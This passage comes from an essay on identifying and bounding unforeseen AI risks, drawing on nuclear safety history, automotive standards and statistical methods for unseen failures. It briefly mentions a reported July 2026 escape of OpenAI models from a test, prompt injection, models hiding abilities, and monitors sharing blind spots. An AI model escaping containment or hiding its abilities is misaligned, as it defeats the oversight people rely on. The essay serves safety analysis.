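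These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Google doesn't report what another method would have found in the same systems, or how many of the hundreds of scenarios would ever have caused an outage. The claim about the four incidents also assumes that somebody would have picked out the right warnings and acted on them in time.

The method takes skill as well. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says a typical diagram of a Google system has only 10 to 15 boxes, but people find it hard to choose the right ones. Two days of training on the diagrams alone didn't make them proficient. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, and most attendees didn't go on to try it on their own systems.

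Experienced engineers can struggle too. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project whose talented, highly educated team had spent several years applying STPA to a high-consequence information system without getting the expected results. The auditors checked the team's work against an industry standard for STPA published in 2025. So a developer's statement that it "did an STPA" reveals little about how thorough the search was, although outsiders can check the work against the standard.

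### A model with no fixed purpose

Pipes, engines and quota programs are each built for a specific purpose, but a frontier model may schedule maintenance for one customer and help another write a wedding speech. Its developer doesn't know most of its uses in advance.

This is a serious problem for HAZOP, because the guide words narrow the search only when the intention is specific. A developer can write down that its model should be "helpful and harmless", but it is unclear what "reverse" or "less" would mean here, and "other than harmless" covers every danger. STPA has a similar problem with its diagram, since a developer can't draw the arrows between its model and everything that millions of users might connect to it.

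One reply is to analyse each deployment instead of the model. The hospital agent may be able to write speeches, but it can give the technicians only one kind of instruction, so the analysts can go through the dangerous cases in an afternoon. They also begin with the losses they want to prevent, which are far fewer than the model's uses. A bank and a hospital use a model for different things, but both want to avoid causing deaths.

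This reply works well for a hospital but less well for the developer, which has to decide whether to release a model before most of its deployments exist. Some dangers appear only across deployments. If a thousand hospitals use the same agent, it may book the same manufacturer's technicians in the same week, and no single hospital's analysis would reveal the shortage. Each new tool also changes the diagram. Once the hospital agent can order spare parts, the analysts have a new instruction to examine.

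A developer can still analyse its own organisation, which stays much the same whatever people use the model for. People there decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a model. Withdrawing a model too late is dangerous for almost any kind of harm, so analysts can ask how the people who can withdraw it would learn that something was wrong. Suppose users' complaints go to a support team that only handles billing and passwords. Analysts can see that reports of harm wouldn't reach the people who need them, even if nobody has thought of emotional dependence on chatbots. Fixing this would help the developer notice a harm sooner, though it wouldn't tell the developer which harm to expect.

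A capable model may also act through connections that analysts left off their diagrams. Before OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, analysts could have asked what would happen if the test's isolation failed, but they probably wouldn't have drawn an arrow from the test to Hugging Face.

### Adaptations for AI

Several researchers have tried to adapt these methods to AI. Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries and suggests how AI companies could use them. It classifies STPA as a technique for analysing risks, and recommends others, such as scenario analysis and risk taxonomies, for identifying them. That classification makes sense if identifying a risk means naming a kind of harm, because STPA's users have to name their losses at the start, but it makes less sense if it includes finding unspecified routes to those losses,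 as STPA's users have done in aircraft. Koessler and Schuett don't expect the ten techniques to be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but they think companies should at least learn from established practice.

Rismani and colleagues (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three kinds of AI system: one based on linear regression, a simple statistical method; one that learned through trial and error; and one that generated content with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They found that the main steps carried over with a few adaptations, and they turned the adapted steps into a guideline called PHASE. Their analysis covers the development process as well as the finished system, so it can trace a harm back to the people who can prevent it. The case studies show that analysts can apply STPA even when they can't see how a system's model reaches its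 outputs, but they don't establish whether analysts would find most of the dangers of a frontier model with thousands of uses.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) instead adapts a method used for nuclear plants. Analysts start with an event such as a broken pipe and draw a tree of what could happen next. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup pump fails one time in 100, both happen about once in 100,000 years if the failures are independent. Engineers can often estimate these numbers from records of similar pipes and pumps, but AI developers have no such records for new abilities.

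Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors sort likelihood and severity into broad bands and write down their evidence and assumptions. Assessors start from aspects of the AI system, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from harms.

This partly gets around the lack of a fixed purpose. An assessor who doesn't know how people will use a model can still ask what could happen if it is very persuasive or has access to a bank account. But the assessor needs to know that the model is persuasive, and someone has to have listed persuasion as an aspect to consider. The final report combines the estimates for every pathway the assessors examined, so it can look comprehensive while leaving out one that nobody thought of. Nuclear engineers argued about the same weakness in the 1970s, when a review led by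 the physicist Harold Lewis questioned whether such an analysis could ever be complete.

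## Why no hazard list is complete, and how nuclear regulators responded

There are general reasons to expect gaps in any list of future dangers, and nuclear regulators have worked for nearly fifty years with a list they know is incomplete. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz et al., 1978) recommended that regulators make more use of probabilistic risk analyses, even though none could ever be complete.

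### Limits on foresight

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the predictor has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so the prediction is no longer about the future.

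Some attacks on AI systems are like this. In 2022, people showed that a language model could follow instructions hidden in the text it was meant to process, which is now called prompt injection. A tester who had thought of this a year earlier could have tried it without further engineering, because the attack requires little more than the idea.

Popper's argument is close to a tautology, though, and shows only that nobody can describe a new idea before someone has had it. People can still predict that new ideas will come, and roughly what they will achieve. The Stone Age predictor could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. Plenty of disasters also need no new idea, because familiar problems such as a stuck valve and a tired operator are enough to cause them.

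Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues from the historical record that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives to their theories. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and later scientists have found a different one that fitted the old evidence just as well. Darwin, for example, proposed that cells all over the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and shape the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material.

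Critics reply that far more people now search for alternatives. Stanford answers that grant committees and peer review may make modern science more conservative. Testers of frontier models are a small community who read each other's threat lists, so his worry seems to apply to them too.

His examples are mostly theories about things nobody could observe at the time, whereas engineers know much more about a pump they designed. Frontier models fall somewhere in between, because developers build them but can't tell from the design what a model will be able to do.

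Barnett and Thiergart add a reason specific to AI in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Developers may be able to bring out an ability that a model hides by training it on examples of the task, but there are no examples of an attack that no human has found. Barnett and Thiergart also note that a system that can teach itself new skills has no fixed set of abilities to list. And if AI systems take over most AI research, human evaluators may no longer understand the work well enough to know what to test.

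A machine will plausibly find routes that people overlook. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake, and the program's own estimate of the chance that a human would choose it was about one in 10,000. But, as with Kasparov's chess, everyone knew the player's goal, so the example is weak evidence about unspecified harms. People can also use AI systems to search for such routes, as OpenAI does in its escape exercises.

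None of these arguments shows how much is missing from a list or how bad the missing items are. An incomplete list might omit a thousand trivial accidents or one catastrophe.

### The cost of writing a threat down

Describing a threat can also make it more likely. In 1999, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a memo that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. The information was already public, but the experts' warnings drew their adversaries' attention to the relevant part.

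This is a weak reason to keep quiet about broad categories today. Anyone planning a biological attack already knows that biological weapons exist, so a company reveals nothing new by listing them in its safety framework. Publishing a detailed route, however, can give an attacker new information.

Computer security has a partial solution. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately, and publishes the details once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. This works because the manufacturer can repair the product. Human immune systems can't be repaired with a software-style update, and a developer that has let people download a model can't make them install a safer one.

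If a developer keeps its detailed threat descriptions private, outsiders can't see which threats it has left out. The developer can show the descriptions to a few trusted evaluators under a confidentiality agreement, but then fewer people are looking for missing threats. So even a developer with excellent foresight may publish a list that nobody else can properly check.

### One meltdown in 20,000 years

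Nuclear regulators wanted a probability for a major accident long before they could calculate one. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated in 1957 that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. It called such an accident exceedingly unlikely but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that a number was possible. In the mid-1960s, a contractor produced estimates as low as one major accident in 10¹⁶ years, which is about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

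The first serious calculation was the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen of MIT led about 60 people, who spent three years and about $4 million on it. They drew event trees to trace what could follow each failure, and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

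Rasmussen's team acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every accident. It thought a serious omission was unlikely, partly because it knew where all the significant radioactive material in a plant was. A large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and the team understood the physical processes that could melt it. Even an accident that started in an unforeseen way would therefore have to melt the fuel to cause a large release, and engineers had studied melting closely.

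Lewis and colleagues spent a year reviewing this work and concluded that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing such trees. They thought what matters is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk.

Nobody claims that a risk analysis covers every possible accident, so in their chapter on completeness, Lewis and colleagues counted an omission as significant only if it would at least double the overall risk. They then asked whether the team had enough engineering insight to list all the accidents of that size, whether it had stopped calculating too soon, and whether failures in several parts of the plant could combine in ways the method couldn't quantify.

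Their evidence was indirect. In the three years since the study, analysts had recalculated several accidents, but nobody had found a new one that doubled the estimate. The operating record added a little evidence, although the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, far too few to confirm a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years. The early steps of an accident happen more often than the whole accident, so the first steps of any common unlisted path to a meltdown might have started to appear.

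Lewis and colleagues knew of one possible case. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. According to Bartel, the fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could no longer monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut it down.

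The reviewers disagreed about how much unlisted accidents might raise the risk. Some thought they might raise it by a small factor, but not tenfold. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the total risk from known and unknown accidents was far below the limit set by experience.

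A list of accidents can also leave out the ways staff might keep them from getting worse. The staff at Browns Ferry improvised, and Rasmussen's team had no way to quantify improvisation. Lewis and colleagues considered this a major reason the study might have overestimated the risk, though they couldn't tell whether its final figure was too high or too low.

### How wide the error bounds should have been

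But they were sure that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way. The study's treatment of control rods, which stop the chain reaction, shows why that range was too narrow.

The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁴. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is

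(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

But suppose that one time in a hundred, whatever disables one rod disables them all. Then the probability is

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

The team treated these two figures as a lower and an upper bound, and took the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two figures would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They would have preferred the team to report bounds instead of a single number, and to use narrower bounds, since the lower one was absurdly low.

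The two bounds differ by a factor of a million, entirely because of causes that the rods share. Comparing the bounds shows how much these causes matter without identifying any of them.

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disputed part of the verdict. Its comparison suggested that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The critics and the industry therefore agreed that the study understated its uncertainty, but disagreed about whether it also understated the danger of reactors.

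The record since then gives a rough check. Power reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's rate about one core would have melted. At least four have, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima, not counting Chernobyl, which had a very different design. That is at the upper end of the team's range, but the sample is very small because a single tsunami caused three of the four.

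### Three Mile Island

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

The accident began when pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. The backup pumps didn't work either, because of an earlier maintenance error. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then failed to close, though an indicator in the control room suggested that it had. Cooling water escaped through the valve while the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that the reactor needed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that mechanical malfunctions had started it and human errors had made it much worse.

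Rasmussen's team had not described this sequence. It had studied a pressurized-water reactor from a different manufacturer, and none of its scenarios had operators turning off the pumps because they misread a meter. But it had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, while most safety work focused on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding.

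The sequence had happened before. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, a former shift supervisor, describes a September 1977 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that also began with a loss of water to a steam generator and a relief valve that stayed open. Anyone who had studied it could have described most of what happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

The accident is therefore poor evidence that people can't foresee what goes wrong in a reactor. The general danger was on the list, and this particular version of it had happened before. Adding more items would not have helped much while the people who ran the plants and wrote the rules paid too little attention to the items already there.

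Robert Budnitz, who sat on Lewis's panel, said in a 2015 talk that the study had missed no important accident sequences. If he is right, Stanford's pessimism about science doesn't easily apply to reactor engineering. But Budnitz must be counting broad types of accident, such as a small leak that operators mishandle, because the study missed the specific sequence of events at Three Mile Island.

### Acting without a diagnosis

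Before the accident, operators in the control room also relied on a list. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that they had to identify the cause of an accident before they knew which procedure to follow. If the cause was not on the list, or they picked the wrong cause, they would carefully carry out the wrong steps.

After Three Mile Island, engineers wrote procedures that don't require a diagnosis. The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) compares the older approach with three newer ones:

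| Approach | What operators need to establish | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Event-oriented | Which event on a list has happened | A relief valve has stuck open, so follow the procedure for that |
| Symptom-oriented | Whether a particular reading is outside its safe limits | The water level is low, so raise it |
| Function-oriented | Whether the plant is still performing a vital function | Several readings show that the core is losing its cooling, so restore it |
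| State-oriented | What condition the whole plant is in | All the readings together put the plant in a certain state, so take the steps for leaving that state |

The newer approaches work because operators generally don't need to know what caused an emergency to make the plant safe. The sequences of events that could overheat a core may be unlimited, but the number of plant states that call for different actions is finite.

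At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators could have compared the temperature of the cooling water with its pressure. Water under high pressure stays liquid well above 100°C, but if the pressure falls far enough, it boils. A procedure can require operators to keep the pumps running whenever the two readings show that the water is close to boiling. This protects the core whether the water is escaping through a valve, a cracked pipe or a route no engineer has thought of.

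A general procedure gives a response that is good enough, but a procedure written for a specific event can give the best response to it. Many plants therefore use both. In one country that the IAEA describes, operators follow the event procedures while a technical adviser monitors the state of the plant and orders them to switch to the general ones if it deteriorates. Someone also has to decide in advance which procedure takes priority when the two conflict.

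The IAEA notes that the newer procedures cover unforeseen events only as far as the working equipment allows. They also depend on instrument readings. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami cut the power to many of the instruments, so the operators also lost the readings they needed to identify symptoms.

### Protection that needs no named cause

The simplest protection against an undescribed accident is distance. In the late 1940s, an American committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping the public away from reactors according to a formula:

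distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts would need a 5-mile margin. The committee wanted this much distance because it knew so little about what could go wrong, and distance would help against any accident whose effects fade with it. But Bartel recounts that the rule quickly became unworkable because the zones extended past the borders of even the vast and isolated Hanford site.

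Regulators came to rely instead on defence in depth, which means putting several barriers between the danger and the public. In a reactor, these include the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and the containment building. Each barrier is there in case the previous ones fail, whatever the cause. At Three Mile Island the tubes failed, but the molten fuel stayed inside the vessel and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

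Barriers give much less protection when one cause can defeat several of them, as with the control rods. Fukushima's backup generators started as planned after the earthquake, but emergency power began to fail when the tsunami arrived.

Guidance that the NRC first published in 2009 uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about risks that may be missing from an analysis, and distinguishes it from uncertainty about the numbers in a model and about the model itself. Analysts know about some of these risks but have left them out, perhaps because they have no good method for assessing them. They can often show that such a risk is too small to matter, or estimate an upper limit for it. For risks that nobody has identified, the guidance offers no calculation and relies on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring of the plant's performance. Regulators therefore don't add a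 number for unknown risks to the total, but they do treat the possibility of such risks as a reason not to base decisions on the total alone.

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to be able to keep their fuel cool if they lose all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, whatever external event causes the loss. Operators first use the equipment built into the plant, then portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally equipment from elsewhere. The industry keeps spare sets in Memphis and Phoenix that can reach any plant within about a day.

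A portable pump helps only if it survives the event and somebody can connect it. Choosing the equipment also required engineers to know that a reactor needs water and power. Rasmussen's team identified the loss of all power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC didn't issue a rule about it until 1988. The portable equipment protects against a harm that engineers had understood for decades, even if nobody has specified the events that could cause it.

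### Why a model is harder to protect than a reactor

All these measures work backwards from a small number of bad outcomes. Engineers know they are trying to prevent a large release of radioactive material, and they know where the material is. A general-purpose model has no equivalent single source of harm. It could help someone make a weapon, mislead a patient or foster emotional dependence, and there is no physical stage at which an engineer could stop all of these harms.

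A model that runs on its developer's computers can affect the world only through its outputs and the tools it can use, and the developer can monitor both. But while nobody wants radioactive material to leave a reactor, people pay for a model's outputs. The developer therefore has to let most outputs through and stop the harmful ones, which requires some idea of what harm looks like.

The nuclear approach therefore works best for outcomes that have already been named. A developer can write a symptom-based procedure for escape. If a model under test contacts any address outside the test network, the developer cuts the connection and stops the run, then finds out how it happened. A procedure for emotional dependence would be much harder to write, because talking to a chatbot for six hours a day might be a symptom, but a programmer might also do so for work.

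The lesson about shared causes also applies to AI. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to do a job, a second to check its work and a third to look for suspicious behaviour. If all three copies have the same blind spot, the developer may have only one layer of protection instead of three, and multiplying their failure rates would repeat the mistake with the control rods. Layers of different kinds, such as a human reviewer and a network that physically can't reach the internet, are less likely to fail together.

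### Recovering from what nobody foresaw

If people can't list the harms or contain them at a single point, they can still try to get better at recovering from them. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. A society that tries to prevent every imaginable harm devotes most of its resources to harms that never happen, leaving less for the one that does. Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people know fairly well which danger is coming and can do something about it. Otherwise, he preferred general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, which people can use for almost any purpose.

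Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this idea to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to invest in measures that would help under many futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger cybersecurity. They also think many defences belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can scan messages for fraud whether a person, a current model or a future one wrote them.

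They are wary of restricting powerful models to a few companies as a safeguard, because those companies would become a single point of failure. This concern resembles the nuclear engineers' concern about shared causes of failure, but it supports a different policy.

The case for resilience is strongest when a harm is limited, visible and reversible. A bank can refund a stolen payment and change its checks the next day. Nobody can undo the deaths of millions of people in an engineered pandemic, and learning from a mistake is of little use if there is no later chance to apply the lesson. Resilience still helps, since good hospitals and fast vaccine production reduce deaths from any pandemic, but it is a poor reason to worry less about preventing one.

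The speed of change also matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, which would leave time to notice problems and adapt. Someone who expects a few years of very rapid progress will have less faith in institutions that need several years to write a rule. The NRC took 13 years to act on the danger of losing all power, and reactors changed much less in that time than AI models do in one year.

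Finally, people can't recover from a harm until somebody notices it. A power outage is obvious within seconds. But if a chatbot's users gradually withdraw from their friends, each of them may seem to have an ordinary private problem, and only someone who can compare many cases can see the pattern.

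## Estimating how much testing has not yet revealed

By counting how often things go wrong across many cases, statisticians can estimate how common unseen failures are without describing them. This directly answers the claim that a test needs a named threat, but the method depends on assumptions that are often false for AI.

### What a run of clean results shows

Suppose a hospital tries out its AI scheduling agent 3,000 times and nothing goes wrong. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very surprising. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

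(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, because at any higher rate the chance of n clean runs would be less than 5%. For the hospital, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 runs aren't enough to show that.

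The bound covers failures by every route, including routes nobody has thought of, because p is the total probability of failure. Similarly, a hospital can count how often a ward lacks a defibrillator without knowing why it is missing.

Published test results often don't fit the formula. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* and similar work on AI agents warn that a clean record bounds the risk only when combined with a model of how failures happen. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that its model attempted up to 30 times each. Neither count can simply be used as n, since 3,000 attempts at one task reveal little about other tasks. A reported "0%" with no total is even less informative,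 because it may be rounded.

Even when runs are independent, the number of runs a developer needs grows quickly as the harm gets rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% error level. AdvBench, a common safety benchmark, has 520 prompts. But 520 clean results are only about 1.3 times as likely at a harm rate of one in 2,000 as at one in 1,000, so they barely help to distinguish the two rates. The paper concludes that the eight test suites it checked are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

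### Counting the failures seen only once

Long tests usually do find failures, and their pattern is informative about what is left. Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attempts to get a model to misbehave. It finds some kinds of failure again and again, and 18 kinds exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is

18 / 2,000 = 0.9%

This is because any of the 2,000 attempts could have come last. The last attempt would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other attempt had found the same kind, which is true of 18 attempts. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park while working on the German Enigma cipher.

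The algebra gives the same answer. If failure kind i appears with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the expected share of kinds seen once in n attempts is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the expected chance that an attempt after the first n − 1 reveals a new kind of failure. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a test of n − 1 attempts, and slightly too high for the full test of n. It does not require knowing how many kinds of failure exist or how common they are.

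An estimate that is slightly too high on average can still be too low in a particular case. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends one such estimate to software developers as a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. In the paper's simulation with 25 reports and 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance only 53% of the time.

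A cautious developer therefore needs to add a margin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

where γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 2,000 attempts and γ = 5%, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the guarantee allows the true chance to be as high as 12%. The formula is loose because it has to work for any mixture of common and rare failures. To get the margin down to one percentage point, the red team would need about 257,000 attempts.

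The 0.9% also doesn't measure severity, since a misspelled name and a deleted patient database each count as one kind of failure. It doesn't measure how many kinds are left either, because the total would be 0.9% whether there were nine kinds that each occur once in 1,000 attempts or 9,000 kinds that each occur once in a million.

The red team could count only severe failures instead. If it found none in 2,000 attempts, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, which is far too reassuring. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15%, which still allows up to 15,000 severe failures in 10 million uses.

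### Deciding when to stop

Developers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They look at the results, test some more and stop when the figures seem good enough, so they are more likely to stop during a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an upper bound that stays valid however often a developer checks it.

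Their method resembles a series of bets. Suppose a gambler wants to show that the chance of the next attempt revealing a new kind of failure is below 1%. Under one betting strategy, the gambler's money grows by 0.5% after each attempt that reveals no new kind and shrinks by 49.5% after each attempt that does. If the true chance is 1% or more, these bets can't make money on average, so a large profit is evidence that the chance has dropped below 1%. The full method combines many bet sizes and starting times, because the chance of finding something new falls as testing continues.

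Li and colleagues tried the method on SWE-Chat, a collection of records of AI coding agents working for real users. The method's bounds were tighter than those from a Good–Turing method corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than a Good–Turing bound that is valid only if the developer checks once.

The developer doesn't need a complete list of failures before testing starts. For example, a failure can count as new if none of the developer's existing fixes would have prevented it. A person or program still has to judge whether each output is a failure.

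### How the car industry treats unknown scenarios

Carmakers face a similar problem, because nobody can list every situation a car will meet on the road. Their standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448, covers dangers caused by inadequacies in a system's specification or performance, such as a camera that works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. The goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from these inadequacies (ISO, 2022).

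The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles the scenario, and engineers confirm this by testing | Engineers change the design, then check that the remaining risk is low enough |
| Unknown | The car would handle the scenario, but nobody has checked | Engineers search for these scenarios and estimate the risk from those they haven't found |

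The aim is to reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios, largely by finding them. dSPACE's *Navigating the Road*, a guide from a company that sells testing tools, describes using simulations to do this. Engineers then treat each scenario they find like any other known danger.

No search finds everything, so the standard doesn't require a complete list. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the standards body ASAM, the safety argument rests on proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and on a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones. The standard also has a section on observing cars after release.

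An annex to ISO (2019), an earlier version of the standard, gives an example of setting and validating an acceptable false alarm rate for automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. The trigger might be a shadow, a metal drain cover or something no engineer has imagined, but a test driver can count unnecessary stops without knowing what causes them. If a fleet drives 3 million kilometres without an unnecessary stop, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of one per million kilometres.

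This is good evidence that engineers can estimate the risk from unspecified routes to a known harm. The method works partly because a test driver can recognise an unnecessary emergency stop within a second. Rarer events require much more driving. To show that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million kilometres, a company would need about 300 million kilometres of driving without a death.

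### Failures too rare to test for

Two 1993 papers worked out what this means for computers that control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would have to wait more than a million years to see one failure with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

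Engineers hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. Under their assumptions, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

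t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, but only a 10% chance of another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours, one must first observe a billion.

Stronger confidence requires evidence from outside the test. The developer's history is one possible source, but if a company's methods have worked on all eight of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives only a 90% chance that they will work on the ninth. Another option is to have several teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. The benefit is limited because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

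The reliability that testing can support depends on the system and the budget. Some authors cite Littlewood and Strigini as having shown that testing can never support a claim beyond a fixed level, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two say they set no such limit. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the procedure that marks each output right or wrong can be trusted.

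A developer can run a million test conversations with a language model in parallel, which nobody can do with test flights, but someone still has to judge each conversation. Even if all million were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, and deployed models answer billions of queries a day.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, note that a model gives varying answers to the same query. A model that usually refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas may comply once in a million times. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. This probability is informative even if the model refuses throughout the test.

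In a larger set of queries, the most dangerous one is usually more dangerous, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular pattern. Written as a power of ten, the top elicitation probability has an exponent that shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exponent shrinks by a third:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
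|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (about one in 460) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (about one in 60) |

A developer could measure the first two rows and forecast the others. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the main tests of the most dangerous query, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from the average query underestimated it 72% of the time. A smaller experiment measured whether any useful instructions appeared in the model's answers, which is closer to real misuse. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than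 half the time.

These results are impressive for such small tests, and they cover dangerous queries nobody has written yet. But the researchers named each behaviour in advance, and for chlorine gas they looked for the word "bleach". The method therefore helps with unspecified routes to a known harm, but can't forecast a harm nobody is measuring. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and assumed that both contained the same kinds of query.

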